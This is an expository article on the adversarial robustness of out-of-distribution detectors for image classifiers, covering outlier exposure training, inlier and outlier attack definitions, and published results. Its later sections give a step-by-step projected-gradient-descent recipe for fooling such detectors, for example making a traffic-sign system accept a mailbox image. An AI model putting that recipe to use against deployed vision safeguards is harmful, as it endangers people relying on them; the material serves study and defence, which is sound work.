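# Adversarial robustness of out-of-distribution detectors trained with outlier data

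## How classifiers are trained to reject unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs of a kind that a machine-learning model was not trained to handle. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, usually with no option for anything else, so a network trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a dog as some digit. A detector works alongside the classifier, scoring each input and comparing the score with a threshold to decide whether to reject it. Rejected inputs can go to a person or to a more cautious fallback. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an automated diagnosis system applied to a disease missing from its training data. If the system confidently diagnoses a disease it was trained on instead, the resulting treatment may be fatal.

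An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that the classifier learned to label. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of its classes. Many of the best detectors also learn from outliers, which are extra training examples that stand in for unfamiliar inputs. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses "outlier" for training data and "OOD" for test inputs. This distinction is useful because nobody can collect in advance every kind of input a detector will meet. Adversarial robustness concerns a harder case, in which someone makes a small, deliberate change to an input to alter the detector's decision. Most of the research deals with image classifiers.

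### From class scores to a decision

A classifier with ten classes ends in ten numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Suppose a photograph produces a logit of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and eight ones, which add up to 431.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 93.5% for "cat", 4.7% for "dog" and about 0.2% for each remaining class. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 93.5%. A second picture with logits of 2, 1 and eight zeros has a confidence of 40.8%. With a threshold of 70%, the detector accepts the first picture and rejects the second. The confidence here is always at least 10%, because the ten probabilities sum to one.

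Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple rule, maximum-softmax detection, as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It requires no change to the classifier.

Researchers usually measure a detector's performance with two numbers. The first is the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of OOD test inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution test inputs. If it accepts 2,000 of 10,000 OOD inputs, the FPR is 20%. Lower is better. The second is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value near zero means that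 the detector ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on them even when its confidence values make no sense as probabilities.

### Why rejection has to be trained

Classifiers often give absurdly high confidence to unfamiliar inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90%, because real digits tended to receive even higher confidence. On letters in printed typefaces, the average confidence was 92% and the AUROC fell to 85%.

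Ordinary training adjusts a network only on labelled in-distribution images and does not constrain its output on other inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied a large family of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that moving an input far enough from the origin in almost any direction brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

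The proof rests on geometry. Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is an affine function of its input, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore cut the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the outermost regions stretch to infinity. Now take an input x and scale it up, following the ray αx as α grows. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot come back to it. With only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must end up in an unbounded one and stay there. Inside that region the gap between the logits of classes k and l has the form

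α·(vₖ − vₗ)·x + constant

where vₖ and vₗ are rows of the region's matrix. Unless two rows tie, one class pulls ahead of all the others at a steady rate, and the softmax exponentiates the lead. A lead of 10 over nine rivals already gives a confidence of 99.96%. The theorem assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which is a weak condition for a network after normal training.

Rescaling the softmax after training does not help, because the largest logit's lead over the others keeps growing even when divided by a constant. Other architectures, such as radial basis function networks, avoid this problem. Each unit in such a network responds to the input's distance from a stored training point, and its response approaches zero far from that point. The logits therefore become nearly equal, and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes.

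The theorem relies on scaling inputs without limit, so it does not directly cover valid images, whose pixels have a limited range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise images until ordinary classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and no more than about 28 on three other datasets. After they clipped the scaled images back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above 95%. Training for low confidence around noise raised the digit classifier's median factor to about 3·10¹⁵, a very large improvement in practice. The theorem still holds, so training can lower a ReLU network's confidence in the region that contains valid images, but not everywhere.

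### Outlier exposure

The standard method for doing this is outlier exposure (OE), from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For a classifier, training minimises

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ·E[H(U; p(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over in-distribution images x with correct class y. It is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second averages over outliers x′. There H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U, which gives every class 1/K, and the network's probabilities:

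H(U; p) = −(1/K)·(log p₁ + … + log p_K)

With ten classes, the lowest possible outlier loss is log 10, about 2.30, which the network reaches when all ten probabilities are equal. If the 93.5% "cat" picture were an outlier, its loss would be 5.17, and the loss for the 40.8% picture would be 2.60. The gradient of this loss with respect to logit k is pₖ − 1/K, so each training step lowers the logits of classes with probabilities above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it.

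The weight λ sets how much the outliers count in the combined loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, chosen so that classification accuracy would barely change. They kept the training outliers separate from the OOD inputs used in their tests. Usually they fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten passes over the data with the combined loss. Training with outliers from the start takes longer but worked better. On one ten-class task, it gave a classification error of 4.26%, compared with 5.27% after fine-tuning and 5.16% without outliers.

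A variant adds a class for "none of these", giving the network K + 1 classes. Every outlier carries the extra label, and the extra class's probability is the rejection score. *ATOM* uses this form, as does one of the detectors in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images. That detector learns the extra class from labelled examples of the OOD data, so its performance is roughly the best achievable with that knowledge.

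The two designs are closer than they look. Let q be the probability that an input is in-distribution as opposed to an outlier, and c the probability of its likeliest class if it is in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a perfectly trained extra class outputs 1 − q, while the confidence of a perfectly trained OE network is

q·c + (1 − q)/K

For q = 0.6, c = 0.9 and ten classes, that comes to 58%. An OE detector's score thus depends on both whether the input resembles the training outliers and whether it clearly belongs to one class. The detector can therefore still reject an input that looks nothing like the outliers if it doesn't clearly belong to one class.

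### The usual datasets

Most experiments in this field use a few datasets of small images. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters in the same style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The two have no classes in common, although the trucks in CIFAR-10 resemble the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, also at 32 by 32 pixels.

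Near-OOD inputs, such as letters shown to a digit classifier or CIFAR-100 photographs shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, resemble the in-distribution data. Far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers or random noise shown to a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, clearly differ from it. The boundary is a convention, but results on the two kinds can differ so much that an average over both hides most of the useful information.

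Early work took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 pixel pictures from the web. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out offensive images in it. The CIFAR images also came from this collection, and Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that pictures of CIFAR-10 classes remained even after they had filtered out the CIFAR images themselves. Training on these pictures as outliers pushes the network towards uncertainty about objects it should recognise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide a cleaned subset of 300,000 images as a substitute in the code repository *outlier exposure*. Other groups have moved to different collections, so results from different years often use different outliers.

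### Results on unperturbed inputs

In the original experiments, OE greatly improved detection on unaltered inputs. The table gives averages over many kinds of OOD input. Hendrycks and colleagues reverse the definition of a false positive given above, so the last two columns show the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

| Classifier trained on | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, with OE | False alarms, maximum softmax | False alarms, with OE |
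|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The house-number classifier was trained with web photographs as outliers, yet it also became better at rejecting emojis and street-sign letters, so the benefit can extend well beyond the kind of outlier used in training. But these averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier are synthetic patterns such as noise and blobs. Results on near-OOD inputs are less consistent. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3% for the CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images.

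Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding an extra class for outliers was less competitive than outlier exposure (OE). In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the two designs using the same network, training schedule and outliers, and found almost no difference. Averaged over all their settings, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 19.5% for OE and between 19.3% and 19.6% for the extra class, depending on the score, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. Their comparison is the more convincing one because they trained both designs equally.

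Researchers are still changing the recipe. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform target. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, they argue, and forcing equal probabilities on it destroys that information. Their method trains each outlier towards a softened copy of the network's own prediction, and the degree of softening is itself learned. They ran it alongside OE and maximum softmax on a common benchmark, with these FPRs at 95% TPR:

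| Trained on | OOD inputs | Maximum softmax | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

Here OE helped the CIFAR-100 classifier far more on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD ones, the reverse of what one would expect from the 2018 results. This is probably because the outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, and other Tiny ImageNet classes made up part of the near-OOD test. Strong results on CIFAR do not necessarily carry over to larger images. On ImageNet-200, which has larger and more varied photographs, OE barely improved on the classifier without OE, and two methods that use no outliers had a far-OOD FPR of about 25%.

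In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fit one low-dimensional subspace to the network's internal features of in-distribution images and another to those of outliers. They then score a new input by which subspace reconstructs it better, without using the class probabilities.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model's output changes. Early work targeted the class label, making a network mistake one familiar object for another. Attacks can also target the detector. Chen and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign system whose detector should reject a picture of a mailbox. After a small perturbation, the detector accepts the picture, and the classifier labels it as a speed limit of 70.

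Researchers usually limit the size of a perturbation with a budget, written ε, which caps the change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one level. The cap applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR image can change by the full budget at once. In 2020 experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is between two and three brightness levels and hardly visible. The MNIST budget is about 76 levels, which is clearly visible, though a digit usually stays legible.

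Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a perturbation within the budget. The attacker picks a quantity to increase, such as the confidence on an OOD input, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each step moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the quantity, then returns any pixel outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest allowed value. In one test, Hein and colleagues took 200 steps of 0.0075 within a budget of 0.3, enough to cross the allowed interval more than twice. This raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on noise images from 82.5% to 100.0% and lowered the AUROC from 82.7% to 3.5%. When PGD finds no harmful perturbation, a better search might still find one. The same kind of search also works on detectors trained with outliers. Chen and colleagues used it to raise the share of OOD inputs that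 an OE detector accepted from 3.66% to 99.94%.

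## Deciding which perturbed inputs the detector must withstand

Before measuring how well a detector resists attack, researchers have to decide which of its decisions count as mistakes. They agree that a slight change to an OOD input should not make the detector accept it, but they disagree about whether it is also a mistake when a slight change makes the detector reject an input from one of the classifier's own classes.

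### Two attacks and two ways of counting errors

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both cases with a traffic-sign system. In an outlier attack, the attacker perturbs an OOD input, such as a picture of a mailbox, so that the detector accepts it as a traffic sign. In an inlier attack, the attacker perturbs a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. Even if the classifier reads the sign correctly, the system discards its answer and the car may drive on.

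The same five researchers wrote *ATOM*, which counts only outlier attacks. Their paper on both attacks introduced a training method named ALOE. The two papers define a detector's worst-case error differently. In *ATOM*, Chen and colleagues use two separate rates:

false negative rate = E over x from P of 1[G rejects x]

false positive rate = E over x from Q of max over δ in Ω(x) of 1[G accepts x + δ]

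Here G is the detector, P is the in-distribution, Q is the distribution of OOD test inputs, and Ω(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may use on x. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an OOD input counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation gets it accepted. In-distribution inputs stay as they are. The ALOE paper puts a maximum on both sides and averages them:

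error = ½ · (E over x from P of max over δ in Ω(x) of 1[G rejects x + δ] + E over x from Q of max over δ in Ω(x) of 1[G accepts x + δ])

A detector might reject 5% of unaltered in-distribution inputs and 40% of them under attack, and accept 60% of OOD inputs under attack. Averaging the two rates used in ATOM (5% and 60%) gives an error of 32.5%. The ALOE formula uses the two rates under attack (40% and 60%) and gives 50%, the same error as for a detector that accepts everything.

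The choice also changes what the FPR at 95% TPR means, because its threshold depends on the in-distribution scores. If 95% of in-distribution images have a confidence above 0.7 when unaltered, but above only 0.4 after an inlier attack, the threshold must drop from 0.7 to 0.4 to keep the TPR at 95%. The detector then accepts every OOD input with a confidence of 0.5, perturbed or not. An FPR measured under both attacks is therefore not comparable with one measured under outlier attacks alone, even at the same perturbation budget.

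*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a defence against attackers who know the network's parameters and can perturb both in-distribution and OOD inputs. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) treat the two attacks as one operation with opposite signs, in which the attacker lowers the score of an in-distribution input or raises the score of an OOD input. They also found that two existing detectors, ODIN and PRO, resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other, so good results against attacks on OOD inputs are not evidence of resistance to attacks on in-distribution inputs.

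### Whether a perturbed in-distribution input still belongs

In the ALOE paper, Ω(x) contains the perturbations that preserve an image's meaning. A stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it is still in-distribution and that the detector should accept it. In their experiments, the attacker may use any perturbation within the budget, so the argument also requires all of them to preserve meaning. This is a safe assumption at their default budget of 1/255, which is a single brightness level.

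In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) question whether a detector should withstand every perturbation of an in-distribution input. A picture with something like ordinary camera noise added is still in-distribution, but other perturbations may make it so atypical that the detector should arguably reject it. They accept that an imperceptible change should never turn an OOD input into an in-distribution one, because the two differ in meaning. Their method, ProoD, protects only OOD inputs.

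*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the features of adversarial examples follow a measurably different distribution from those of ordinary data. But an image can be statistically unusual and still belong to a known class. For example, a car should still stop when fog makes a stop sign look unusual. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) similarly argues that benchmarks should not count images of known classes as OOD just because their appearance has shifted, since a model should generalise beyond its training data. Rejecting such images may be hard to avoid in practice, however. In the *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) experiments on seven detection algorithms, rejecting many images of new classes always meant also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

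There is no independent standard for deciding whether a perturbed input counts as OOD. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that fixing an absolute boundary for OOD data in advance would require a perfect detector. In their study of skin photographs, they counted images with ink marks as OOD even though the lesions belonged to the trained classes. They justify detecting such images on the grounds that the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink. By this criterion, whether to reject a perturbed stop sign depends on whether the classifier still classifies it correctly.

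Meinke and colleagues also leave in-distribution inputs unprotected for the more practical reason that protecting them usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues reported in 2020 that an earlier method with proved robustness for perturbed in-distribution images reached 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, while their own classifier, with guarantees only around OOD images, reached 90.1%. On SVHN the figures were 85.2% and 96.3%. The loss is especially large for methods that come with proofs, though. Chen and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy for ALOE, which offers no proof and was tested mainly at the smaller budget of 1/255.

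Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods, which left large gaps between performance on training images and test images, and is not inherent in the data. This weakens the case for ignoring inlier attacks as a matter of principle, but a builder who has to use an existing method still loses accuracy.

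The choice also depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person promptly looks at every rejected image, an inlier attack mostly wastes that person's time, so protecting only OOD inputs is reasonable. Inliers need protection too when an attacker gains from the rejection itself, for example by making cars ignore stop signs.

### Attacks aimed at the classifier

Most research on adversarial examples concerns an older kind of attack than these two, which changes the class label a classifier assigns to an in-distribution image without regard to the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), uses "robust OOD detection" for withstanding attacks on the detector and "unified robustness" for handling both adversarial examples aimed at the classifier and ordinary OOD inputs with a single method.

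Detectors rarely flag adversarial examples aimed at the classifier. Chen and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 1/255 and passed the results to nine detectors, which flagged between 4.0% and 13.0% of them as OOD. At a 95% TPR, they would flag about 5% of ordinary images. For CIFAR-100, the range was 0.06% to 8.1%. The lowest figure came from maximum-softmax detection, so far fewer attacked images than ordinary ones fell below its threshold. This makes sense because an attack that pushes a network towards a wrong label can also make it very confident in that label.

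Chen and colleagues take these low rates as support for their view that such examples are in-distribution. This inference is weak because we can't tell from a detector's output whether that output is correct. The same detectors also accept many attacked OOD images, even though a perturbed image of a mailbox, for example, still doesn't show a traffic sign.

Results at a larger budget are more mixed. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, using classifier-directed PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, 13 of the detectors missed more than 91% of the examples. One based on nearest neighbours missed 65%, and two based on the Mahalanobis distance missed 48% and 49%. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features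 lie from the average for each class, allowing for how the features vary together.

Some perturbed images look unusual inside the network, as Meinke and colleagues would expect, but which ones do depends heavily on the attack. On ImageNet, one Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 99.95% against PGD examples but only 52.9% against examples from a single-step attack with the same budget. Lorenz and colleagues nevertheless keep the ALOE definition and describe adversarial examples as altered versions of in-distribution data.

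Classifier-directed attacks also complicate the two-sided goal. A detector that withstands every inlier attack must accept every small perturbation of a stop sign, including one that causes the classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Accepting that image is correct under the ALOE definition but dangerous for the car. A system protected from inlier attacks therefore needs a robust classifier too, and ALOE trains for both at once.

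### Two meanings of "near the boundary"

Researchers often describe difficult OOD inputs as near the boundary, which can mean two things. One is that the inputs resemble in-distribution data in content, the sense behind the labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD". Studies use these labels differently. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, reserves "far-OOD" for datasets that differ from the in-distribution data in visual style or domain as well as in meaning, while Anthony and colleagues note that many studies use "near-OOD" for a hard detection task.

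The phrase can also refer to an input's distance from the detection boundary, meaning the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the detector's decision. This distance depends on the detector, so retraining can change it, whereas the content of a photograph stays the same.

An input can be far away in content and still lie very close to the detection boundary. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 detector trained with outlier exposure, using a budget of 0.01:

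| OOD inputs | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, under outlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs (near-OOD) | 92.4% | 11.0% |
| SVHN house numbers (far-OOD) | 97.6% | 3.7% |

House numbers were easier to reject than CIFAR-100 photographs before the attack but harder after it. Testing only on inputs that resemble the training classes could therefore miss the inputs most vulnerable to attack.

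Even without an attacker, outliers that look more like in-distribution data are not always harder to detect. In the skin-lesion study, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which looks more like the lesions, than for black ink. Anthony and colleagues found that most of the 40 methods they tested did worse on the less similar inputs. The drop averaged only 1.5 percentage points for methods based on the classifier's confidence, but 7.1 for methods based on internal features.

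In the EMNIST letters, an "i" or an "l" can be indistinguishable from a digit even to a person, and some "T"s look like digits too. Such an image is labeled a letter because the writer meant a letter, but the pixels don't show this. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore say that nobody should expect an AUROC of 100% for separating letters from digits. Their best detector reached 99.0% on unperturbed letters.

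A large budget adds to the ambiguity because perturbations within it can change an image's meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. They counted a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. With a budget of 0.3, their automated method succeeded for 21% of images and manual editing for 26%. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%.

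The altered images were still digits, so they remained in-distribution. But if a budget of 0.3 can turn a 3 into a 5, it can probably turn some letters into digits, which a detector would be correct to accept. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same budget in their MNIST tests, where they could prove an AUROC under attack of 99.4% for greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs but only 3.3% for letters. Some of the shortfall on letters may reflect errors that no detector could avoid.

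### How much room each attack needs

Even where membership is clear, withstanding both attacks requires a wider gap between in-distribution and OOD inputs than withstanding one. For example, if each input is a single pixel value, in-distribution values might go up to 0.40 and OOD values might start at 0.45, with the detector accepting everything below a threshold t. The gap is then 0.05, and the perturbation budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

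- **Outlier attacks only.** The attacker can move an OOD input from 0.45 down to about 0.419. Any t between 0.40 and 0.419 rejects it and still accepts all unaltered in-distribution inputs.
- **Inlier attacks only.** The attacker can move an in-distribution input from 0.40 up to about 0.431. Any t between 0.431 and 0.45 accepts it and still rejects all unaltered OOD inputs.
- **Both attacks.** The threshold would have to lie above 0.431 and below 0.419, which is impossible.

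An attacker can reach 0.425 from either 0.40 or 0.45 with a change of only 0.025. The detector must give the same answer in both cases because the input is the same, so one of the attacks succeeds. To withstand both, a detector needs a gap of more than 2ε, about 0.063. With a gap of 0.05, it could withstand attacks from both sides only up to a budget of 6/255, counting in whole brightness levels.

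The same reasoning applies to full images. If an in-distribution image and an OOD image differ by less than 2ε at every pixel, the image halfway between them lies within the budget of both. Yang and colleagues prove a result in the other direction: when two classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier withstands perturbations of up to r on both. Applied to a detector, their construction uses the score

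f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest OOD input − distance from x to the nearest in-distribution input) / 2r

An unaltered in-distribution input scores at least 1, because its distance to the in-distribution is zero and its distance to the nearest OOD input is at least 2r. Moving it by up to r changes each distance by at most r, so the score changes by at most 1 and cannot fall below zero. An unaltered OOD input scores −1 or lower, so the same move cannot raise its score above zero.

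The classes within common datasets seem to be far enough apart. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, more than three times the 0.063 needed for a budget of 8/255. For SVHN, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicated or very noisy examples. But these distances are between classes in one dataset, and the gap that matters for a detector is between in-distribution inputs and whatever OOD inputs it will meet. For a handwritten "l" that matches a digit 1, that gap is practically zero, and no threshold withstands either of the two attacks.

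## Attacking a detector trained with outliers

Outlier exposure (OE) does not find a detector that withstands attack, even where in-distribution and OOD inputs lie far enough apart for one to exist. On CIFAR-10, an attack that takes ten gradient steps per image and changes pixels by at most one brightness level is enough to eliminate OE's advantage.

### The attack, step by step

In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues set out a form of PGD for detectors that compare a classifier's confidence with a threshold. It assumes that the attacker has the network's parameters and can therefore compute gradients. Given an image x, a budget ε, a step size ξ and a number of steps m, the attacker does the following:

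1. Pick a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε and with x + δ still a valid image.
2. Run x + δ through the network and compute a loss from the class probabilities. For an OOD image, the loss is the entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). For an in-distribution image, it is H(U; p), the loss that OE minimises on outliers.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and keep only the signs.
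4. Move each entry of δ by ξ in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Return any entry that has left the budget, or pushed its pixel out of the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. Go back to step 2 until m steps are complete.

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Ten equal probabilities have an entropy of 2.30, while the "cat" picture with 93.5% confidence has an entropy of 0.32. Lowering the entropy of an OOD image concentrates the probability on one class. The attacker doesn't choose which class, since any confident answer gets the image past the detector. For an in-distribution image, the attacker lowers the same loss as OE, but by changing the pixels instead of the network's weights.

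Keeping only the signs matters a good deal against an OE network. The derivative of the entropy with respect to logit k is

−pₖ·(log pₖ + entropy)

With ten equal probabilities, log pₖ is −2.30 and the entropy is 2.30, so the derivative is zero. An OE network gives nearly equal probabilities on many OOD images, so the gradient there is tiny, and steps proportional to it would barely change the image. A signed step moves every pixel by the full ξ however small the gradient is, unless it is exactly zero, which the random start makes unlikely.

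Chen and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 1/255. Each step is as large as the budget, so two steps in the same direction move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

For detectors with other scores, only the loss in the attack loop changes. A Mahalanobis detector measures an image's distance to the nearest class at several layers of the network, and a logistic regression combines these distances into a probability p that the image is in-distribution. The attacker increases −log(1 − p) for an OOD image, which pushes p up, and −log p for an in-distribution image, which pushes p down. The full detector also shifts each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance. The attack by Chen and colleagues omitted this step but still raised the detector's FPR on CIFAR-10 from 31.01% to 89.75%.

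When the network has an extra class for outliers, the attacker lowers the probability of that class. For confidence-based detectors, the attack in *ATOM* raises H(U; p), the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction, on OOD images instead of lowering the prediction's entropy. Chen and colleagues ran this attack for 40 steps of size 1/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

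### Why outlier exposure fails

The OE loss depends only on the network's output at the outliers. Training makes the ten class probabilities nearly equal at each outlier, but it does not directly limit how quickly they change as the pixel values change. A network that gives every class 10% at an outlier x has the lowest possible loss there, even if one class reaches 98% at x + δ.

Training on many outliers forces the network to keep its confidence low across many parts of the input space, which is why it generalises to new photographs. But an attacked image differs from the original by a faint pattern, chosen pixel by pixel, that ordinary photographs probably almost never contain, so even a huge collection of outliers may include no examples of it.

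A linear illustration shows how little the attacker needs. The gradient in it is an assumed value, and real networks are linear only over short distances. Suppose that all ten logits are zero at an OOD image, so that each class has a probability of 10%. Near this image, one logit changes as

z₁(x + δ) = z₁(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂

with one term for each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image, while the other nine logits stay put. The attacker's best choice is to move every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. All the terms are then positive, and the logit rises by

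ε·(|g₁| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|)

If the gradients have a mean absolute size of 0.5, the rise at a budget of 1/255 is 3,072 × 0.5 / 255, or about 6.02. The exponential of 6.02 is about 413, so the confidence becomes 413 / (413 + 9), which is 98%. A gradient of 0.5 is modest, because changing one value from black to white would move the logit by just 0.5.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the detector's confidence. If every gradient has a size of 0.5 and the signs of the changes are random, the terms mostly cancel. The logit typically moves by about 0.11, and a rise of that size takes the confidence from 10% to 11%. Someone who checked this detector with random noise would conclude that it was stable.

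By the same arithmetic, a defence that keeps the confidence below 50% must limit the rise in the logit to less than log 9, about 2.2. This requires a mean absolute gradient below 0.18 at a budget of 1/255 and below 0.023 at 8/255. The OE loss has no term that reduces the gradients.

Robust training of the classifier leaves a similar gap, because it too covers only the surroundings of its training images. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. They picked a class at random and tried to push each image into it, with these success rates at the same budget:

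| Starting images | Attack reached the chosen class |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 22.9% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% |

Digits were harder to perturb successfully than CIFAR-10 images, and Sehwag and colleagues could only guess why. Every other kind of OOD input was easier than CIFAR-10. The successful noise images had a mean confidence of 86%, high enough to pass many confidence thresholds.

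A proof of robustness around in-distribution images did not help either. Against an MNIST classifier with such a proof at a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time when it started from digits and 72.1% of the time when it started from ImageNet photographs. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of digits and the photographs lie outside them.

### How far detection falls

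The table gives OE's results from the two sets of tests by Chen and colleagues. FPR is measured at 95% TPR, and each figure is an average over six OOD test sets.

| Trained on | Inputs attacked | Budget | FPR, before → under attack | AUROC, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | OOD only | 8/255 | 0.60% → 69.36% | 99.88% → 52.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | OOD only | 8/255 | 3.66% → 99.94% | 98.82% → 0.34% |
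| CIFAR-100 | OOD only | 8/255 | 49.21% → 100.00% | 88.05% → 0.94% |
| Traffic signs | both | 1/255 | 0.02% → 25.85% | 99.92% → 96.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | both | 1/255 | 4.47% → 99.99% | 98.54% → 25.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | both | 1/255 | 56.49% → 100.00% | 87.73% → 2.94% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows have almost the same FPR under attack, but for different reasons. At 8/255, the attacked OOD image scores as more familiar than the real CIFAR-10 image in almost every pair. At 1/255, the inlier attack accounts for part of the FPR by lowering the threshold.

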